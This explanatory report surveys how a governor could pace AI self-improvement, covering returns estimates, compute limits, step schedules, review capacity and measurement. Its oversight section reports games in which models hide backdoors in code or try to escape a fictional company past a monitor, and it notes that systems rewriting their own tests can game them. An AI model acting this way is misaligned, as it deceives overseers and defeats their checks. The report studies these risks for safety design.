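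These probabilities mostly reflect the ranges Forethought chose for its inputs. Its estimate of the returns ratio starts from a finding by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, that training efficiency in image recognition doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of researchers. Forethought doubles this figure because better training also makes systems more capable, then raises it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training. It then lowers the figure to 3 because the number of chips for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer collect the easy ideas at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen over time. Each of these adjustments is a judgement. Forethought then gives equal weight to each proportional step between 0.4 and 3.6, which puts 58% of the probability above 1. Its estimate of about 60% for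 the chance that progress accelerates at all therefore comes from the choice of range, and Forethought itself has little faith in the specific numbers.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written partly by researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, uses estimates of the returns ratio by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Ho and Whitfill's central values for three fields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months, and a year's worth at today's pace would take about five weeks.

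In Forethought's simulations, the ratio falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. At the central values, it drops from 1.2 to 1 over the first sixth of the distance to the limit, and progress slows from then on.

Forethought estimates how far AI training is from the limit of efficiency by comparing AI with people. Training the first AI that could do all AI research might take 10^28 calculations, while a human lifetime of learning takes something like 10^24. Allowing for error, that gap is a factor of 10^2 to 10^6. Human learning is probably not at the limit either, because the brain sees little data for its size, much of that data is irrelevant to any one job, and people can share what they know only through language. Forethought multiplies the gap by a further 10^4 to 10^10 to account for this, giving a total of 10^6 to 10^16. The largest observed gain in training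 efficiency it cites is a hundredfold over three years, so most of this range is guesswork.

That distance applies only to the software feedback loop. In a second loop, AI helps design better chips. Forethought estimates the historical returns ratio for chip design at about 7, or about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, but warns that both figures may be too high. Returns that strong would sustain acceleration more easily than the returns to software, but Chan and colleagues point out that manufacturing and construction usually delay each hardware improvement by years. In a third loop, better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips. A simulation with a fixed stock of chips leaves out the second and third loops, so it shows what could happen even if a governor stopped all hardware purchases.

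### Why growth might level off without help

The strongest argument for an intrinsic bound starts from the need for experiments. In Forethought's equation, more labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. At the equation's central values, a thousand times as many AI researchers with the same chips for experiments would make progress about eight times as fast. If progress instead requires researchers and experiments in fixed proportions, most of those researchers would be waiting for chips and progress would not speed up at all. Developers spend as if experiments matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

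Chan and colleagues read the limited data as suggesting that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, and more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Nobody has settled the question with data from inside the laboratories. As an inexpensive first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

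A related problem is that many past improvements in algorithms worked mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used in training. If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further adds nothing. Researchers measured most past progress in algorithms while computing power was growing four- or fivefold a year, so the record may greatly overstate what better algorithms could do on a fixed stock of chips.

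Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress, and people may have little to teach a system that surpasses them. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and check whether they work. In biology, checking often requires a slow and expensive physical experiment. The shortage might therefore slow AI progress in biology without slowing AI research itself, which consists largely of programming. Cunningham and colleagues consider this kind of narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than acceleration across all abilities.

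Some stages of the work are inherently slow. A large training run can take three months or more. Forethought replies that a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. With a 30-fold gain, the developer could train in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing power. The developer could also improve an existing model repeatedly instead of training a new one. Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how far these methods can go.

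Finally, AI may speed up some parts of research and not others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process a million times cheaper, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI improves the parts it is good at, then stalls until AI can improve the rest.

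The theoretical argument for a bound predates the current evidence. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) replied to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had modelled the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall pointed out that if resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence grows by a constant amount each year.

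Benthall then asked how a program could become better at prediction, which he considered essential to intelligence. It could calculate more accurately until its calculations were perfect, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It could not sensibly change its starting assumptions without new evidence, which has to come from outside. He concluded that self-modification alone could not cause an intelligence explosion, and that people worried about AI should turn to policy on data access and storage.

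His argument is stronger for a lone program than for a company, which can buy chips, collect data, and have its AI systems run experiments to produce new evidence. Like the other arguments for a bound, it gives a good reason to expect growth to slow at some point, but no estimate of how far away that point is.

### Gain, difficulty and delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines several of these factors in one number. It resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the average number of people each patient infects. Burtsev's number measures how much further improvement each small improvement in AI causes:

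R = χ × a / σ

The gain, a, is how much a small increase in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research. Chi (χ) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and deployment and reaches the next system. Sigma (σ) is how quickly further progress becomes harder. The effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

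The formula does not include the baseline speed of research, which Burtsev writes as r(t), so a developer who doubles its budget may progress much faster while R stays the same. The formula also leaves out the delay before an improvement helps with research, but this delay limits how quickly amplification can happen. With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, a small lead in capability takes at least ten months to double, however many chips the developer has. With a delay of a year, it takes at least 20 months. A governor that lengthens the cycle therefore slows amplification without ending it. If reviewers instead blocked half of the gains that now reach the next system, R would fall from 1.5 to 0.75 and amplification would stop.

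In Burtsev's model, amplification would be hard to spot early, because when R is just above 1 it is so slow at first that it looks like ordinary progress. In one scenario, R rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before AI reaches broad human-level competence. That brief period still helps bring the milestone forward from 24 years to about 13. In another, R never reaches 1, and feedback brings the milestone forward by less than three years. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has yet directly measured the gain or how quickly research becomes harder.

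R can also differ between one company and a whole industry. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain amplification alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. A designer who estimates growth from a single developer's internal data could miss this.

### What the 2026 evidence shows

Most of the available measurements come from the developers themselves or from surveys. Cunningham and colleagues and Chan and colleagues report the following.

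| What changed | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic | Anthropic | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision | Anthropic | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August |
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | Anthropic | About 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
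| Productivity gain that Anthropic's staff report | Anthropic | About 4 times |
| Productivity gain that technical workers report | METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that goes to internal coding by AI | OpenAI | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |

AI is clearly doing much more of the work, but this doesn't establish how much faster the work gets done, because the parts people still have to do may limit the overall speed. The 26% also depends on how Anthropic classified tasks, and the company has said that it used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI's figure measures the company's spending on AI coding, not the benefit it gets from it. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

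Cunningham and colleagues try to establish whether the loop already sustains its own acceleration. Progress does so, in their model, if capability would keep speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing power. They multiply three quantities together and check whether the result exceeds 1:

- How much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this to 1.
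- How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
- How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. They set this to 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

The unknown second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

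Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. If engineers' productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff report, it has risen by an average of 9% for each point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very probably too high. A twofold rise, the top of METR's range, would mean only about 4% a point. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain its own acceleration but is getting stronger, and Chan and colleagues agree.

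This is the most useful calculation so far for a designer, but it is too uncertain to rely on heavily. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of a tenfold gain a year for the whole process of building a model, and using that in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%. The loop would then sustain itself if productivity had really risen fourfold, but not if it had only doubled.

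The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Better estimates need figures that developers mostly keep private, especially how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

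### A range of doubling times

The evidence supports only a range of forecasts. The table applies Forethought's formula to the low, median and high values for the initial speed-up and the returns ratio. Like Forethought, it assumes that software was doubling every three months before AI took over the research. It keeps λ × α at 0.3 and leaves out training time and the eventual limits of software.

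| Case | First doubling after full automation | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: speed-up of 2, returns ratio of 0.4 | 46 days | 7.4 years | 2.8 years |
| Central: speed-up of 8, returns ratio of 1.2 | 11 days | 14 weeks | 8 days |
| Fast: speed-up of 32, returns ratio of 3.6 | 3 days | 16 days | 15 hours |

The slow and fast cases each combine two extreme values, so both are unlikely. They also leave out training time and chip growth, which a designer can add. The fast case is impossible if every new system needs a three-month training run, so its speed depends on how much a developer can improve a model it has already trained. In the slow case, more chips would soon matter more than better software. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has been doubling about every seven months. A developer whose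 stock kept pace would double its AI workforce at the same rate, even if its software stopped improving. The slow case is therefore slow only if something also limits the supply of chips.

The range also indicates how much warning to expect. In the central case, the main sign is that software's doubling time falls from three months to 11 days as AI takes over the research. Overseers can watch this and respond if it happens gradually over several years, but they may see it only afterwards if a developer hands over the work all at once. Each later doubling takes just 3.5% less time than the one before, a change that an imprecise test of capability would probably miss. Overseers who tested the system monthly would find that software had improved more than sixfold between tests.

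## Choosing what to limit and how fast to raise it

If software can improve sixfold between one monthly test and the next, the designer of a governor has to decide beforehand what to limit and how quickly to raise the limit. The obvious choice is capability, since that is what people worry about, but it is hard to measure, and nobody can test a system until it exists. Many proposals therefore limit an input to development, such as computing power ("compute"), which is easier to measure but a weaker indicator of what the system can do.

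### What a governor can limit

| Quantity | What the limit slows | What it leaves free | How easily outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The growth of each new model | Better algorithms, experiments and scaffolds | Fairly easily, because large runs need many scarce chips |
| Compute for experiments | The search for better algorithms | Ideas that need little testing | With difficulty, because the same chips also train models and serve customers |
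| Total running compute | The number and speed of AI systems at work | How the developer divides its chips between uses | Fairly easily, from chips and electricity |
| AI research labour | The volume of research that AI does | Human researchers and better AI workers | With difficulty, because labour has no agreed unit |
| Generation time | How often a new system appears | The size of each improvement | Easily for large training runs, poorly for scaffold changes |
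| Permission to change given components | Particular routes to improvement | Gains through the permitted routes | From access records, if the developer keeps them honestly |
| Tested capability | Improvement by any route | Abilities that the tests miss | Only with access to the system and good tests |

A limit on training compute alone would miss most of the computing used for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A limit on total running compute covers experiments too, but a developer can get around it by moving chips from serving customers to research. If 30% of its chips are used for research and 70% for serving customers, it can double its research computing without buying more chips.

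Limiting AI research labour slows progress less than proportionally. At the central values of Forethought's model, a developer that cut its AI workforce to a tenth would still progress about half as fast as before. If a shortage of chips for experiments had already left many of those workers idle, the developer could cut the idle ones without slowing down. Labour is also hard to count, since an AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person could count as one worker or as 30.

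*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) assesses how hard it would be to collect figures like these. It rates the number of researchers, the division of compute between uses and the share of spending that goes to capital as relatively straightforward. It also considers lists of what AI systems have permission to do a feasible starting point. Counting the errors that human reviewers missed takes the most effort. The paper suggests that developers protect trade secrets by reporting some figures to governments in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. A governor would need figures for each developer, because it has to know when a particular developer reaches its limit.

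No quantity in the table is both closely related to the danger and easy to check. A sensible design would base the schedule on tested capability, then add limits on compute and permissions in case the tests miss something. Limits on permissions matter most for the parts of the system that produce the measurements. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues warn that a system allowed to rewrite its own tests can learn to game them.

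### Aguirre's limits on compute

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes limits on compute in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of a longer essay about artificial general intelligence. He wants governments to cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10^27 calculations and a system's speed at 10^20 calculations a second. A system running at that speed would take about 116 days to perform 10^27 calculations.

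Aguirre chooses compute because software is easy to copy and change, while advanced chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. A few large companies control the supply, so a government could verify the limits with their cooperation. Chips can also carry security features like those that disable stolen phones. These features could report where a chip is, restrict which other chips it may connect to, or slow the system down. They could also stop the chip after a set number of calculations until it receives a new licence.

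The essay's appendix *Example implementation of a gate closure* describes how remote permission would work. A cluster would need regular permission from a remote "governor" if its chips have high-speed connections and can together perform 10^18 calculations a second, which takes about 1,000 chips that each manage 10^15. The governor would receive data about the cluster's activity along with requests for more computation. The threshold looks low enough for its purpose, because a cluster just below it would need about 32 years to perform 10^27 calculations.

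The counting rules, in the appendix *Compute accounting technical details*, are especially relevant to self-improvement. Aguirre counts every calculation that could have changed an output, including the training of any earlier AI that contributed to it, back to the most recent point where a person made a significant change to the input. Suppose each generation of a fully automated loop takes 3 × 10^26 calculations. The third generation would bring the total to 9 × 10^26, and the fourth would exceed the limit even though its own training was no larger than that of earlier generations.

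But if a person significantly changes the input, the earlier part of the count no longer applies, and the appendix does not define "significant". Trial models that people train and then discard on their own judgement don't count. The rule therefore restrains a loop without people much more than one in which people make occasional changes, and it leaves a good deal of experimentation unrestricted.

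Aguirre's caps are level limits, because he wants to prevent superintelligence rather than pace its arrival. He also suggests forbidding systems that can improve themselves autonomously. However, his example implementation lets an international agency lower the caps to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if there is strong evidence of safety, such as a mathematical guarantee. If the agency raised the caps repeatedly in small steps, it would be operating an expansion governor.

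He acknowledges that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. As chips improve, a fixed threshold would apply to ever smaller clusters and perhaps eventually to single chips, which would make monitoring more intrusive. Better algorithms might require a lower cap or make compute largely irrelevant.

### How a compute limit leaks

Better algorithms weaken a compute limit because they get more out of the same chips. Researchers describe the combined effect of chips and algorithms as effective compute, the amount of computing the old software would have needed to produce the same result. Suppose the limit lets a developer double its chips each year while its software becomes three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year. If automated research raises the software gain to tenfold, effective compute grows twentyfold a year under the same limit.

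| | Software efficiency triples each year | Software efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute per year if chips double | 6 times | 20 times |
| Growth over three years | 216 times | 8,000 times |
| Change in chips each year that would let effective compute only double | Cut by a third | Cut by four-fifths |

The bottom row shows how hard it is to stop the leak by limiting chips alone. A regulator would have to take working chips away from the developer every year, and at a faster rate as AI research improved. The regulator would also need to know how much the software had improved, and the developer would know this first.

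Aguirre's fixed cap would have the same problem. If software efficiency rose tenfold a year, the agency would have to lower the cap from 10^27 to 10^24 calculations within three years to keep effective compute constant. Aguirre proposes that developers report models that use more than 10^25 calculations, so a developer could then exceed the lowered cap without having to report the model.

The leak may be smaller than these figures suggest. Some past software gains may have depended on growing compute, so a tight limit on chips might slow software progress too. But if a designer relied on this and was wrong, they would have no protection, so the compute limit needs a capability test alongside it.

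Freezing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, also doesn't stop the developer or the AI from rewriting the scaffold of tools around the model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues distinguish such rewriting from giving the same system more time to search for an answer and from training the model further during use. An auditor who checks only whether the weights have changed would detect the further training but miss changes to the scaffold.

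How much those tools add seems to depend on the model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This worked better than processes laid out in advance when the model was strong, but worse when it was medium. If that pattern is general, a rule that ignores scaffolds will miss more of the capability they add as models improve.

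### What the control theorems prove

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* makes a stronger claim for limits of this kind. Operators in its framework can cap a facility's power, slow its computing jobs, restrict the flow of data or block progress until the system passes an evaluation. The paper says these controls have "provable guarantees" that keep growth within safe bounds, but its main theorem about them proves a narrower claim.

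Let I be capability, and suppose that some permitted choice of controls always keeps its growth rate at or below a function a(I). Suppose also that this integral is infinite:

∫ ds/a(s), taken from the starting level I₀ to infinity

Then capability cannot become infinite in a finite time. This is Ord's test for singular growth, applied to a limit on the growth rate instead of the growth rate itself.

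Growth that meets this condition can still be far too fast for anyone to manage. If a(I) = 100I, with time in years, the integral is infinite and the theorem applies, but capability could multiply by about 10^43 in one year. The paper also claims, mistakenly, that capability stays bounded if a(I) never exceeds some fixed number. A system that may gain at most five points a year can gain five points every year and eventually pass any level.

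The theorem assumes that suitable controls exist, and the paper leaves out the detailed designs for them. It also assumes that:

- capability and resources change smoothly enough for the equations to have a single solution;
- any interference between them stays within known limits;
- the controls respect the physical limits of the facility;
- operators can infer capability from benchmarks whose tests and scoring stay fixed.

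The last assumption is demanding for a system that keeps improving, because it may soon get nearly everything on a fixed benchmark right.

The paper has a separate theorem for limits on power and data, with a further condition. Growth can be no faster than the service the facility can supply multiplied by a function of capability, Φ(I), and Φ must pass the same integral test. Φ passes if progress on a fixed power supply rises in proportion to capability, but fails if progress rises with the square of capability, in which case a power cap no longer rules out a singularity in the model. The guarantee therefore holds only if the software feedback loop is weak enough, and the designer doesn't know whether it is. A schedule that limits the size and frequency of capability increases doesn't need this assumption, provided that someone can measure the increases and enforce the limits.

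### Limiting control and knowledge instead

A more basic objection is that governors limit the wrong thing. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that an AI's effect on the world depends mainly on what it knows and what it has the power to do. A mediocre system that controls a power grid can do far more harm than a brilliant one with no access to a laboratory, a bank account or the internet. Luuk gives the example of Archimedes, who could not have discovered relativity however clever he was, because he lacked two thousand years of observations and mathematics.

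Luuk defines intelligence as skill at choosing which hypothesis to test. In his model, an agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses is productive, its chance of choosing a productive one is β + (1 − β)r. An agent with a β of 0.9 can therefore find productive hypotheses at most nine times as fast as one with a β of 0.1, however difficult the problem. Intelligence doesn't shorten the tests. In simulations where each physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to finish with physical tests, compared with 9.4 with digital ones.

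This bound offers limited reassurance because it depends on which agents Luuk chose to compare. Against an agent with a β of 0.009, the ceiling is 100, and speed-ups in the simulations reached 55. Nobody knows where people or future AI systems would fall on this scale. Each agent also keeps the same β throughout and cannot invent a quicker test, so the model leaves out self-improvement.

Luuk accepts that physical delays offer much less protection in purely digital fields. AI research is largely digital, so this exception covers much of what a governor would limit. Experiments on AI still take chips and time, which is a reason to limit the compute available for them, because that slows self-improvement directly.

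He also presents advocates of limiting intelligence with a dilemma. If improvement is fast, nobody can reduce a running system's intelligence quickly enough, so containment has to be ready in advance. If improvement is slow, limits on control and knowledge have time to work. But a governor is itself a form of containment set up in advance, because it withholds permission for the next improvement rather than reducing a running system's intelligence.

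One of Luuk's own results supports this. When he made agents wait for authorisation at certain points, the advantage of a highly intelligent agent over an ordinary one in the digital case fell from 8.6 times to 2.8. To see why, suppose one agent finishes a project in 100 days and another in 10. If each must also wait 30 days for approval, they take 130 and 40 days, and the faster agent's advantage falls from 10 times to 3.25. A minimum generation time similarly reduces the advantage of an AI that does research much faster than people can.

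Luuk is right that a governor doesn't replace limits on access. A system that improves slowly can still do serious damage if its operators give it passwords and money, and commercial pressure pushes them to do so. Restricting what the system knows seems less useful inside an AI company, because a system that does AI research has to know how the company builds AI. Restricting what the system controls is more suitable there. A governor should cover permission to change the training code, the tests or the monitoring software, because that permission is a form of control.

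### Step, interval and ceiling

Three numbers define a simple schedule: the largest step the system may take, the shortest interval between steps and, if there is one, the final ceiling. If each step multiplies the limit by g, and n intervals have passed since the start, the limit is:

S = S₀ × gⁿ, up to the ceiling

If the limit rises 20% each quarter, it reaches about 2.07 times its starting value after one year and about 1,470 times after ten. The table compares this with some alternatives.

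| Largest step | Shortest interval | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 months | 1.46 times | 45 times |
| 20% | 3 months | 2.07 times | 1,470 times |
| 25% | 3 months | 2.44 times | 7,523 times |
| 44% | 6 months | 2.07 times | 1,470 times |
| 107% | 12 months | 2.07 times | 1,470 times |

Even a small increase in the step, from 20% to 25%, makes the limit five times as high after ten years as it would otherwise have been. A designer should therefore not commit to a step size for ten years. It would be safer to set the step for a year or two and then require a new decision.

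Three of the schedules allow the same growth in ten years but pose different risks. With a 20% step, overseers compare each new system with a slightly weaker one, whereas with a 107% step they must assess a system more than twice as capable as any they have checked. Smaller steps are easier to inspect but leave less time for each inspection.

A ceiling is appropriate where overseers can't yet say what evidence would show that the next step is safe. If the limit rises 20% each quarter and the ceiling is ten times the starting level, the limit reaches 8.9 times that level after three years, and the next step would exceed the ceiling. Everyone would know three years ahead when a decision on raising the ceiling was due. Aguirre's caps are ceilings that stay in place until countries agree to lift them.

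### How large a step overseers can check

The largest safe step depends on how far a system can surpass its overseers before they stop noticing problems. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having language models compete, with one trying to misbehave undetected and another trying to stop it. The researchers measured general ability in Elo points, the units of a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead gives the stronger player about a 91% chance of winning.

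Engels and colleagues used four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy through discussion. In Debate, a judge decides which of two persuasive models is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful function in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to contain it. They then estimated the overseers' chance of success when the final system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. Their method allows for intermediate steps, in which each system that passes inspection helps oversee the next.

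| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

None of these would be acceptable for a dangerous system, but the differences between them are informative. In the main Debate test, judges improved with general ability while the debaters did not become more persuasive. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because stronger models wrote backdoors that worked rather than because they hid them better. The same increase in capability may therefore be manageable for one kind of oversight and far too large for another.

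Dividing a large step into smaller ones helps only if the overseers start with an advantage. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The next table applies Engels and colleagues' formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming that general ability helps both sides equally.

| Overseer's chance against an equally able system | One step of 400 points | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
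|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 91% | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 99% | 91% | 94% | 93% |

In the top row, smaller steps make matters worse, because each adds another contest that the overseer will probably lose. In the other rows, two steps are better than one, but four are slightly worse than two. A designer should therefore improve the method of oversight before making the steps smaller. Each inspection also has to be very reliable. If failures are independent and each quarterly inspection has a 95% chance of catching a serious problem, the chance of catching one at all 40 steps over ten years is only 13%. Raising that to 90% requires each inspection to be about 99.7% reliable.

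The games are simplified, and an AI told to play at escaping may behave differently from one that is trying to escape. But other evidence also suggests that oversight has limits. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2024 study that found weak models can judge stronger ones in some conditions, but not when the capability gap is too large.

A more capable overseer may not solve the problem. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors on a task that a 20-line program can do. Where a perfect score was possible, the models averaged 39.1 points below it. The more capable models showed no clear advantage, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate one. Seven of the models also tried the task with a checking procedure, and their average shortfall fell from 41.1 points to 16.2, so knowing what to compare mattered a great deal, at least on this task.

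The size of each step should be set relative to what the overseers can do now, with their current tools and procedures. A rule that compares each system only with its predecessor could keep every step at 20% while the overseers fell steadily behind. Before choosing a step size, a designer could test existing systems by having an older model and its human supervisors look for faults that a newer model has deliberately hidden. The step should be no larger than the biggest gap between the two models at which the older model and its supervisors reliably find the faults.

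### How long to wait between steps

The interval between steps has to leave time to test the new system, decide what the results mean and act on them. If testing takes six weeks, the decision two and a repair three, quarterly steps would leave only two of the 13 weeks to repeat a test.

The effect of a delay depends on whether the system can keep improving in the meantime. If the governor is a gate, which stays closed until someone approves the next step, a slow test delays progress but doesn't let the system pass its limit. An alarm halts improvement only after a bad reading, and the system continues to grow until someone responds, so the alarm has to go off early enough to allow for that growth.

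Suppose a system scores 100, its limit is 120, and its score doubles every 90 days. If people need ten days to notice a reading and stop the work, the alarm must go off by 111. The table shows the highest safe alarm level for other doubling times and delays.

| Time in which the score doubles | Ten-day delay | 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 111 | 95 |
| 30 days | 95 | 60 |
| 11 days | 64 | 18 |

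Any figure below 100 means that the alarm would have had to go off before the step began, so an alarm is useless and only a gate can keep the system within its limit. Forethought's central values imply an 11-day doubling for software soon after AI takes over the research, so a governor for that period has to be a gate.

The interval also has to allow for how much work people must review. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a research process needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more code, experiments and decisions, or by leaving fewer people who understand the work in detail. It can also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave extensive records and can help check one another. A company that has the capacity for oversight may still choose not to use it, to save money or time.

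Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 important changes a week and the staff can review 1,200. If the volume rises by 20% with each step, the staff can just keep up after the first step. After the second, the systems produce 1,440 changes, and 240 go unreviewed every week. The governor should withhold the second step until the company has more reviewers, better tools or fewer changes that need review.

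Too much checking can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models software that decides which of an AI agent's actions to refer to a human reviewer. Dangerous actions get through without review if the software refers too few, but if it refers too many, the reviewer tires and begins to approve them automatically. In this model, referring everything is therefore worse than referring a well-chosen share. The paper assumes that reviewers tire in this way and does not test the result on people. The result is still a reason to prefer a few thorough inspections to a constant stream of small approvals.

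### Dates or tests

A schedule can raise the limit on fixed dates or only when the system passes its tests. Fixed dates are simple to verify and hard to dispute. Developers can plan around them, and nobody gains by rushing a test. But with fixed dates, the limit rises even if the overseers have found a serious fault or have not finished their work.

A schedule based on tests links each step to evidence of safety. Aguirre proposes something similar for powerful systems below his compute caps. The developer of a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence would need an approved safety plan before training it and an approved argument that the risk is acceptably low before releasing it. Such a schedule is only as good as its tests, which also come under pressure. The steps can also speed up if AI takes over the checking, as with Yudkowsky's counter.

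The two methods work better together. The limit should rise only after the minimum interval has elapsed and the system has passed its tests. The clock should restart at each actual release. Otherwise, if a system waits two extra quarters for a repair, the developer could then take three 20% steps at once, a rise of 73%.

Tests should follow the opposite rule and take place at whichever trigger comes first. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. If effective compute grows sixfold a year, a fourfold increase takes about nine months, so the three-month test comes first. Even at twentyfold growth, a fourfold increase takes between five and six months. The growth trigger would come first only if effective compute grew more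 than 256-fold in a year.

The policy set times for testing but did not limit how much each new model could improve, so it was not a full governor. Its testing schedule also became looser. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger but extended the three-month interval to six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, by version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, reassessment depended largely on training events, such as the end of a round of further training or a jump in effective compute.

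Event triggers suit large training runs because they respond to rapid growth that scheduled tests might miss. They work poorly for an AI that keeps rewriting its own tools, since months of gradual gains may pass without triggering a test. A governor for such a system also needs to run tests at short, fixed intervals.

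## Measuring whether the system is within its limit

Frequent tests help only if their results are reliable, because a governor that acts on a wrong reading can stop a harmless system or let a dangerous one continue. A usable reading has to track the capability that people worry about, arrive before the system has gone far past its limit, and still distinguish a strong system from a stronger one at the top of the range. In 2026, the best-known measure of AI capability had trouble with all three.

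### The same progress on different scales

A schedule that allows 10% improvement a quarter requires a scale on which 10% has a fixed meaning. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses chess ratings to illustrate the problem. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A chess program that gains 100 Elo points a year is improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in strength, because its odds against a fixed opponent rise about 1.8-fold every year. Ord sees no clear reason to call either description the correct one.

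The choice greatly affects how much improvement a governor allows. A 10% step from an Elo rating of 2,000 is 200 points, which roughly triples the odds of winning, while a 10% step from 3,000 raises them more than fivefold. The Epoch Capabilities Index also has a zero point set by convention. From a score of 160, a 10% step would be 16 points, a gain that took Anthropic more than a year, so a limit of 10% a quarter on this index would hardly constrain a developer.

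Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as a thermometer does. But benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better. A designer who trusts only the ranking could define steps by tasks instead of percentages. For example, a rule could bar any system that can complete a month-long research project unaided until its overseers can reliably find sabotage in such a project. The drawback is that nobody could then calculate the limit years ahead.

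### What a run of readings cannot prove

Suppose a system's capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. In economists' usual models, growth that speeds up like this becomes infinite within a finite time. Ord points out that if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never become infinite. It would reach about 1,300 times its starting level after one year and about 3 trillion times after two.

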